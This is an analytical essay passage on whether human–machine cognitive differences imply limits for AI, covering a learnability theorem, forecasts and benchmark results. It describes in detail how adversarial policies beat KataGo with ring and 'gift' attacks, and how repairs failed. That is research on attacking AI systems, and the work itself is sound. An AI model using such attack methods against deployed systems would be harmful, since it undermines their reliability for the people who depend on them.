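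The example shows that a huge number of situations doesn't by itself make behaviour infeasible to learn. It doesn't refute the Ingenia Theorem, which allows for easy distributions, or show that people decide in this way. For example, rain may matter only if the party is outdoors. Accounting for such interactions by giving every pair of features a weight would add 1,770 weights, and the learner would need about 183,000 examples for the same accuracy. If every combination of features needed its own weight, learning would be infeasible.

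A short rule can also be practically impossible to learn from examples. Suppose the person ran the 60 answers through an encryption program with a secret key and accepted if the last digit of the result was 1. The program might be only a few lines long, but someone who had seen thousands of her decisions could predict the next one no better than by tossing a coin. Guerzhoy notes that the theorem's distributions include, for example, cryptographic functions, which nobody has shown to occur naturally in human behaviour.

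Human behaviour probably lies somewhere between the simple weights and the encryption, and there are reasons to expect it to have plenty of structure. Guerzhoy notes that human chess moves follow the rules of chess and that natural images are hierarchical. These examples do not prove that all human behaviour is learnable, and he does not claim they do.

### The right bias for the data

Structure helps only a learner that can exploit it. Suppose the person picks out some of the 60 features and accepts if an odd number of them are present. There are 2^60 possible selections. If the selection is large, a learner that looks for weights and a threshold will do little better than guessing. A learner that assumes an odd-or-even rule can treat each decision as an equation, and about 70 decisions will almost certainly be enough to identify which features count. But this learner would do badly on the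 original rule with weights.

What a learner can learn therefore depends on its inductive bias as well as the data. Guerzhoy cites the No Free Lunch theorems, which imply that no learning method is better than another on an arbitrary problem. But one method can be much better on a particular problem, as convolutional networks are on photographs. A proof that human behaviour is unlearnable would have to rule out every helpful bias an engineer might build in. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find the right bias, but he knows of no proof that finding it is impossible.

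Van Rooij has stated the result in a way that partly concedes this. Neerlandistiek (2024), a website on Dutch language and literature, reports a talk in which she and her colleagues presented the result as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and an inductive bias is such an assumption.

Engineers might also avoid the length limit, since one who can't find a short program may accept one a hundred times as long. The second case in Perfect-vs-Chance only rules out beating 50% with programs no longer than k. If M could return a longer program, that program might beat 50% even in the second case, and the reduction would give the wrong answer. This gap matters less than the one Guerzhoy found, because the encryption example suggests that some distributions would remain unlearnable even without the length limit.

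### Replies and attempted repairs

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed that the theorem covers only distributions that a fast program could generate. This restriction excludes some extremely complicated distributions, but it is far too weak to single out human behaviour, because a fast program can also produce nonsense that no person would ever write.

Another possible defence is that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so their behaviour must include some unlearnable parts. For example, a person can encrypt a message with a secret list of random numbers, and no learner without the list could predict the result. But no other person could either, so this failure hardly shows a lack of human-level ability. People also tend to do long calculations on paper, and the task might become much easier if the data included the intermediate steps.

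Guerzhoy thinks a valid proof is conceivable, but it would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and then show that this behaviour is hard to learn. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. They are right about this, since a guarantee of success would require a method known to work.

In a 2026 follow-up for psychologists, van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem and draw a stronger conclusion from it. They argue that engineers make AI systems in hours, months or years, not millennia, so existing systems cannot realistically have the domain-general capacities that people have. They say that the sun will die out before anyone creates a system with those capacities by machine learning. They do not answer Guerzhoy's objection in the main text. Without an answer, the theorem cannot be used to estimate how long learning from human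 data would take.

They also observe that existing computational models of reasoning, planning or communication turn out to be either tractable but limited to narrow inputs, or general but intractable. This is good evidence that we lack an adequate theory of these capacities. But people do reason and plan in reasonable amounts of time, so the intractable models must have left out whatever makes that possible. The same could be true of AI-by-Learning as a model of how someone might learn to behave like a person.

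### Evolution and childhood

Some process produced human minds, so a theorem that ruled out every process that could produce them would have to be wrong. In their main argument, van Rooij and colleagues come closest to addressing this when they distinguish running a program from finding it. They allow that all human thinking may be tractable, meaning that a brain can do it quickly, even though no engineer could quickly recover the program from examples of behaviour. This explains how thinking can be fast, but not how brains became able to do it.

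The theorem doesn't rule out evolution, which is not a case of AI-by-Learning because natural selection had no human behaviour to copy and kept whatever helped organisms reproduce. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it. This shows that a process without understanding can produce human intelligence, but not that engineers can do the same within decades.

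The follow-up emphasizes limited time, but even the billions of years evolution had would not help much if the necessary work really doubled with every extra digit. Situations of only 200 digits would need about 10^60 steps. Four billion years is about 10^17 seconds, so evolution would have had to complete some 10^43 steps per second. It must have had a much easier problem or exploited some structure in the problem it had.

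Childhood is closer to Dr. Ingenia's task, because children observe what people do in various situations, and within a few years they behave like people far more often than they would by chance. A natural explanation is that they start with a helpful bias. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2023) writes that evolution packed the human mind with powerful "tricks, hacks, and heuristics". Researchers dispute how much of this inherited bias is specific to language, but the argument does not depend on that.

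Dr. Ingenia, however, can use any method, including one that starts with a child's biases, so if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would also rule out childhood learning. Children's success is evidence that a learner with the right starting point can learn human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that engineers have no feasible way to find that starting point. They may be right, but that is a separate claim, which the Ingenia Theorem does not prove.

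Their own advice to cognitive scientists supports this. They recommend looking for a small revision when a theory implies that people routinely solve an intractable problem. The revision should make the problem tractable while keeping the theory's main idea. For AI-by-Learning, the obvious revision is to limit D to behaviour that a human child could learn.

### Human-like behaviour and high ability

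Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human-like or -level" cognition, but their formal condition counts a behaviour as a success only if a person might show it. A program could fail that condition by being better than people. AlphaGo Zero fails it in a position where it finds a winning move that no person would consider. GPT-6 Astra finished the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than a faithful imitation of the human players would have.

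One could repair this by letting B(s) stand for competent behaviours, such as correct diagnoses or winning moves. The proof would work exactly as before, because it doesn't depend on what B(s) means. For the same reason, it would still show only that some distributions are infeasible to learn, not that those for medicine or Go are among them.

Van Rooij and colleagues could object that skill at Go or in small games is narrow, whereas human cognition is general. As *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* explains, the philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant" for AI that is superhuman at some tasks and far below people at others. Current systems may well fit that description, but the theorem gives no reason to think that later systems must.

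The charge that AI systems are decoys is more convincing as a warning to psychologists. In Radboud University's account of the follow-up, the researchers compare AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before anyone knew what caused them. A psychologist would be seriously mistaken to treat such a table as a theory, but a ship's captain could still use it to get into harbour.

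## When a difference from human cognition implies a limit

Most differences between networks and people don't imply a limit unless some further premise connects them with failure at a particular task. A captain, for example, can rely on an accurate tide table even though it doesn't explain the tides. The table below compares the main proposals. Its last column lists findings that would count against each one, some of which researchers have already reported.

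| Proposal | Difference asserted | Ceiling claim? | Prediction for larger systems | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fazi | Human and machine abstractions have no common standard | No | None about ability | People who learn a network's concepts and apply them to new cases |
| Huh and colleagues | None that lasts | No | Representations become more alike | Agreement that stops rising among the strongest models |
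| Ilyas and colleagues | Networks use predictive patterns that people cannot see | No | Continued weakness to attackers under ordinary training | Ordinary training that produces networks attackers cannot fool |
| Kumar and colleagues | Networks may store one idea in unconnected pieces | No | Clumsy generalisation where data is sparse | Orderly structure that appears as a network learns many related tasks |
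| Fodor and Pylyshyn | A network's design does not guarantee systematic thought | No | None about ability | A design that guarantees it without implementing symbols |
| Marcus | Networks need built-in operations over variables | Yes, for networks without them | Repeated failure on new combinations | Networks that acquire such operations in training |
| Chomsky, on children | Children have innate constraints on grammar | Only for a child's amount of data | Trouble with rare constructions unless there is far more text | A network without built-in grammar that learns them from 50 million words |
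| Chomsky and colleagues, on impossible languages | Models learn impossible languages as readily as real ones | No | No preference for real languages | Large models that find impossible languages much harder |
| Chollet | Static networks cannot build new programs for new situations | Yes, for static networks | Little gain on unfamiliar puzzles from size alone | A static network that solves puzzles unlike its training data |
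| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Models lack grounding, motives and a stake in the outcome | Mostly no | More fluent text without judgement behind it | For self-knowledge, models that hold back when they are likely to be wrong; for a stake, no test score |
| van Rooij and colleagues | Nobody can feasibly learn human-like behaviour from data | Yes, for every method | Errors that rigorous tests keep finding | A proof that human behaviour has a structure some method can learn |

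Only van Rooij and colleagues claim a limit for every method of learning. Marcus and Chollet each claim a limit for networks that lack some component, and both have said what to add. The other proposals leave open how capable systems could eventually become, though some predict particular weaknesses.

### Whether only the human mechanism will do

An ability can have more than one mechanism, as birds and aeroplanes show for flight, so a difference from human cognition doesn't by itself imply a limit. It would if only the human mechanism could produce the ability in question. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of solving a Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred set sequences, work towards subgoals such as finishing one side, and need about 50 moves. Their method is simple enough to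 explain in a short booklet. Computers have found the shortest solution from every starting position, which is never more than 20 moves, but these solutions have little structure and fill a gigantic lookup table.

Griffiths explains in a similar way why Go programs' moves can seem strange. Experts have called some of them alien because they could see no goal behind them. People need subgoals because they can't plan a whole game in advance, but a program with enough computation can choose a move simply because it is likely to give a slight advantage many turns later.

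The premise is true by definition if the mechanism is part of what the ability means. For example, if understanding is defined as requiring a body, then a program without a body understands nothing, but we still don't know which questions it will get wrong. To turn the premise into a prediction, someone would have to describe a task without mentioning the mechanism, then rule out every other way of doing it, including ways nobody has thought of. None of the proposals in the table does this.

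### Differences that favour machines

Griffiths argues that much of human intelligence is a response to three limits. People have less than a million hours of experience in a lifetime, one brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy what they know directly into another brain. He traces our ability to learn quickly to the first limit, our habit of breaking problems into parts to the second, and language and teaching to the third. *Less is More* (2025) similarly suggests that the brain's limited energy supply, which restricts working memory, pushes it towards simple and efficient codes.

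Machines don't have to work within these limits. Developers can often give a slow-learning network more data. They can also add computation and copy a trained network exactly.

Identical copies of a network can train on different material and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights, an advantage over people that Geoffrey Hinton has stressed in public talks since 2023. If training raises one weight by 0.3 in the first copy and lowers it by 0.1 in the second, both copies can use the average, an increase of 0.1. Developers already use a similar method to train one model on many chips. Two people can't do this because their brains don't have matching connections, so they have to share what they have learned by talking.

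These differences suggest that machines will outperform people in some areas. They don't favour machines everywhere, because a system that never faced human limits may lack the habits people developed to cope with them. Griffiths names particle physics and cosmology as sciences with very little data, and also mentions software that has to adjust to each new user. Fast learning is valuable in these cases, and a network that needs huge amounts of data may do badly. Copying a system also has a drawback, because every copy has the same faults.

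### Whether anyone can feasibly learn the ability

A second possible premise is that no feasible training method will produce the ability. The Ingenia Theorem was an attempt to prove this, but it shows only that some patterns of behaviour are infeasible to learn, not that human behaviour is one of them. Without a proof, people are the best evidence about what can be learned.

Ilya Sutskever discussed this evidence with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). He mentioned Yann LeCun's observation that people learn to drive with about ten hours of practice. Evolution may explain much of how quickly they learn, because our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years. Sutskever remembers being excited about cars at five, and thinks he could recognise them well enough to drive even then.

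He doesn't think evolution can explain human skill at mathematics or programming in the same way, because they are too recent. Yet people learn them reliably and from few examples. He infers that people have a better general way of learning, not just more inherited knowledge. This is plausible but uncertain, since mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as judging quantities and distances.

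Sutskever takes people as proof that a machine could learn this way. His one reservation is that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the task harder. If he is right, the speed of human learning is evidence of a flaw in current training methods and against a permanent limit, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to find a better method.

A shortage of data, as in languages with few written texts, would limit only the methods that need more than there is.

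### Whether training covers the situations that matter

The remaining premise is that training will always miss some of the situations in which a system has to perform. A system's success rate depends on how often each kind of situation comes up:

success rate = sum over situations of (frequency × success in that situation)

Suppose a program succeeds in 99% of ordinary situations but always fails in a rare kind that makes up 1 in 10,000 cases. Its overall success rate is 0.9999 × 99%, or just under 99%, so an ordinary test would hardly reveal the weakness. Now suppose an opponent can bring about the rare situation 90% of the time. The same program's success rate falls to 0.1 × 99%, or 9.9%.

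Situations missing from training matter if the system's rule fails in them and either they occur often enough in use or someone can cause them. More training helps only if it adds these situations or leads the system to a rule that also covers them. Researchers have tested this thoroughly in Go, where the best programs are far stronger than any person.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo is a leading open-source Go program. Like AlphaZero, it learned mainly by playing against itself and searches ahead before each move.

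Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat the Go AI KataGo. This attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not read the weights.

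The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and this attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

A new attacker trained against the corrected version of KataGo found a deeper weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

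The table shows how often this attacker won against KataGo without the rule about passing. A visit is one step of KataGo's search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Extra search weakens the attack, but it isn't a practical defence because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

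The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. So the attacker did not win by being better at Go in general.

People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used similar attacks against several other leading Go programs.

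### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a ring was already forming. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers that beat the repaired versions. They also tested two other defences. In one, attacker and defender took turns improving over nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness.

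| Defence | New attack | Win rate | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on rings, December 2023 version | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice on rings, December 2023 version | Two-stone "gift" | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on rings, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long, thin ring | 81% | 512 |
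| Transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 78% | 65,536 |

The gift attack exploits a rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. The rule almost never affects the best move in ordinary games, so playing against itself gave KataGo few chances to learn when it matters.

The attacks that used rings are more revealing. After nine rounds, the defender could beat every earlier attacker, but it lost to one that used a ring with a slightly different shape. Tseng and colleagues say that people barely notice such differences and find the variants about equally easy to defend against. The program had apparently learned to handle many particular rings without learning what they have in common, despite training on many examples.

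The transformer's failure shows that the weakness isn't specific to convolutional networks. It may come from self-play, since a program that plays only against itself never faces an opponent that builds a ring and exploits the mistake. Tseng and colleagues consider this likely but did not test it separately.

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that built long, thin rings won only 4% of its games when the defender used 4,096 visits of search per move. In *Adversarial policies in Go*, the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version drops from 65% to 27% when that version's search increases from 4,096 to 65,536 visits. Defending against one known attack takes little computation, and most of the computation in the nine rounds went into finding new attacks. Tseng and colleagues think that a much larger collection of attacks, or a different way of training, might eventually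 make a Go program secure.

The comparison favours people, as it does with adversarial examples, because nobody can search a frozen copy of a human champion for weaknesses. But a person who lost to a ring would probably watch for one in the next game, while these programs' weights stayed the same however often they lost. A program that kept learning as it played might not have this problem.

The attacks show that a program can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that an amateur could avoid, but they don't establish a limit for Go programs in general. We could not infer from KataGo's superhuman play alone that it had learned a human concept of a safe group, and we would badly underestimate the program if we knew only about its blunders with rings.

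### What forecasters expected

Sutskever thinks large models have a similar weakness, and told Patel that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". His example is a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings the first one back when asked to fix the second. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are an even more extreme case of the first student.

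Sutskever suspects that developers partly cause this by designing training tasks that resemble the tests they want to score well on. He expects that models at a hundred times the scale would be different but would not transform everything, so he thinks the field needs new ideas. He runs a company that is looking for such ideas, which gives him a commercial interest in this view.

LeCun is more sceptical about language models. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026) reports his view that they are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He favours systems that learn how the physical world works, largely from video. These systems also use deep networks, and Sutskever expects machines to learn as well as people eventually. Both men therefore predict a limit for current methods, not for deep learning itself.

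The large laboratories, which also have a commercial interest, expect much more from current methods. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and already has the equivalent of a research intern. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

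There is still little independent evidence on how well AI systems do research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general weakness, but they are a reminder that research involves more than carrying out experiments.

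### What has happened since

Scores on difficult tests have risen quickly since Sutskever's interview. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the level saturated. The two sets differ, but the corrections can't plausibly explain such a large increase.

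Epoch combines results from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the newer model 167. That is an increase of about 16 points a year, slightly above the average of 14 since September 2024, so progress by this measure has not slowed.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction reduced recent figures by up to a fifth. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its current tasks can reliably measure.

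These results are evidence against the prediction that current methods would stall in 2026. They don't refute Sutskever, who predicted neither a stall nor low scores. They also can't test his claim about a hundredfold increase in scale, because developers have changed both their training methods and model size. LeCun's claim is about human-level intelligence in general, which none of these tests measures.

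### What the scores leave out

METR's figures depend heavily on the success rate chosen. Its first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. On the S-shaped curve METR fits to such results, these two figures imply about 7 minutes at 90%. A model may therefore finish some tasks that take a person most of a day and still fail on much shorter ones.

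People also fail at tasks, so we would need a matching curve for them to tell how unusual this pattern is and whether it shows that the model generalises differently. METR's tasks also don't include an opponent who looks for the model's weak points, as the Go attackers did, so a model's horizon could double while such weaknesses stayed the same.

Tests with correct answers are also poor at showing whether models respond as people do. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) compared 50 language models with people on 258 published psychology experiments. Many of the questions, such as how much each person is to blame for a bad outcome, have no correct answer. For each experiment, the researchers measured agreement by R², the squared correlation between people's average answers and the model's.

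R² is a lenient measure. Suppose people's average ratings of blame in four stories are 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a model's are 50, 60, 70 and 80. The model assigns too much blame in three of the stories, but R² is a perfect 1 because its ratings rise by 10 points for every 20-point rise in people's. Even by this measure, the best models agreed with people much less than two groups of people agreed with each other.

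| Form of experiment | Best model | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Among open models, larger ones agreed more closely with people in all three forms of experiment. This suggests that scaling reduces the difference, but much more slowly than it raises scores in mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers can train models intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but a computer can't check a judgement about blame.

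On the eleven experiments with published accuracy figures, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%, too small a difference to establish which was better. The model also tended to agree more with people on the experiments where its accuracy was highest relative to theirs. This suggests that the gap between the model and people isn't just a result of the model avoiding human mistakes. Unreliable human data doesn't explain the gap either, because repeating 15 experiments with new participants produced averages that had an R² of 0.84 with the original ones, compared with 0.62 for Gemini.

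Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tried to test something closer to generalisation. They gave models a researcher's earlier work and asked them to approach a new topic as that researcher would. The earlier work hardly helped Llama-3.1, an older open model, which scored 3.02 out of 5 for matching the researcher's basic assumptions with it and 3.03 without it. But a small language model did the scoring, so such slight differences are weak evidence.

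Disagreement with people matters when a model's task is to predict what they will do or to act as they would wish. Persistent disagreement would then limit an ability developers want, though it need not make the model worse at other tasks.

Chollet's objection to tests of skill also applies to these scores, since an examiner who saw only a correct solution could not tell which of Sutskever's students had practised for 10,000 hours. Outside researchers usually can't tell how many similar problems a model was trained on, because the developers of the leading models don't publish their full training data.
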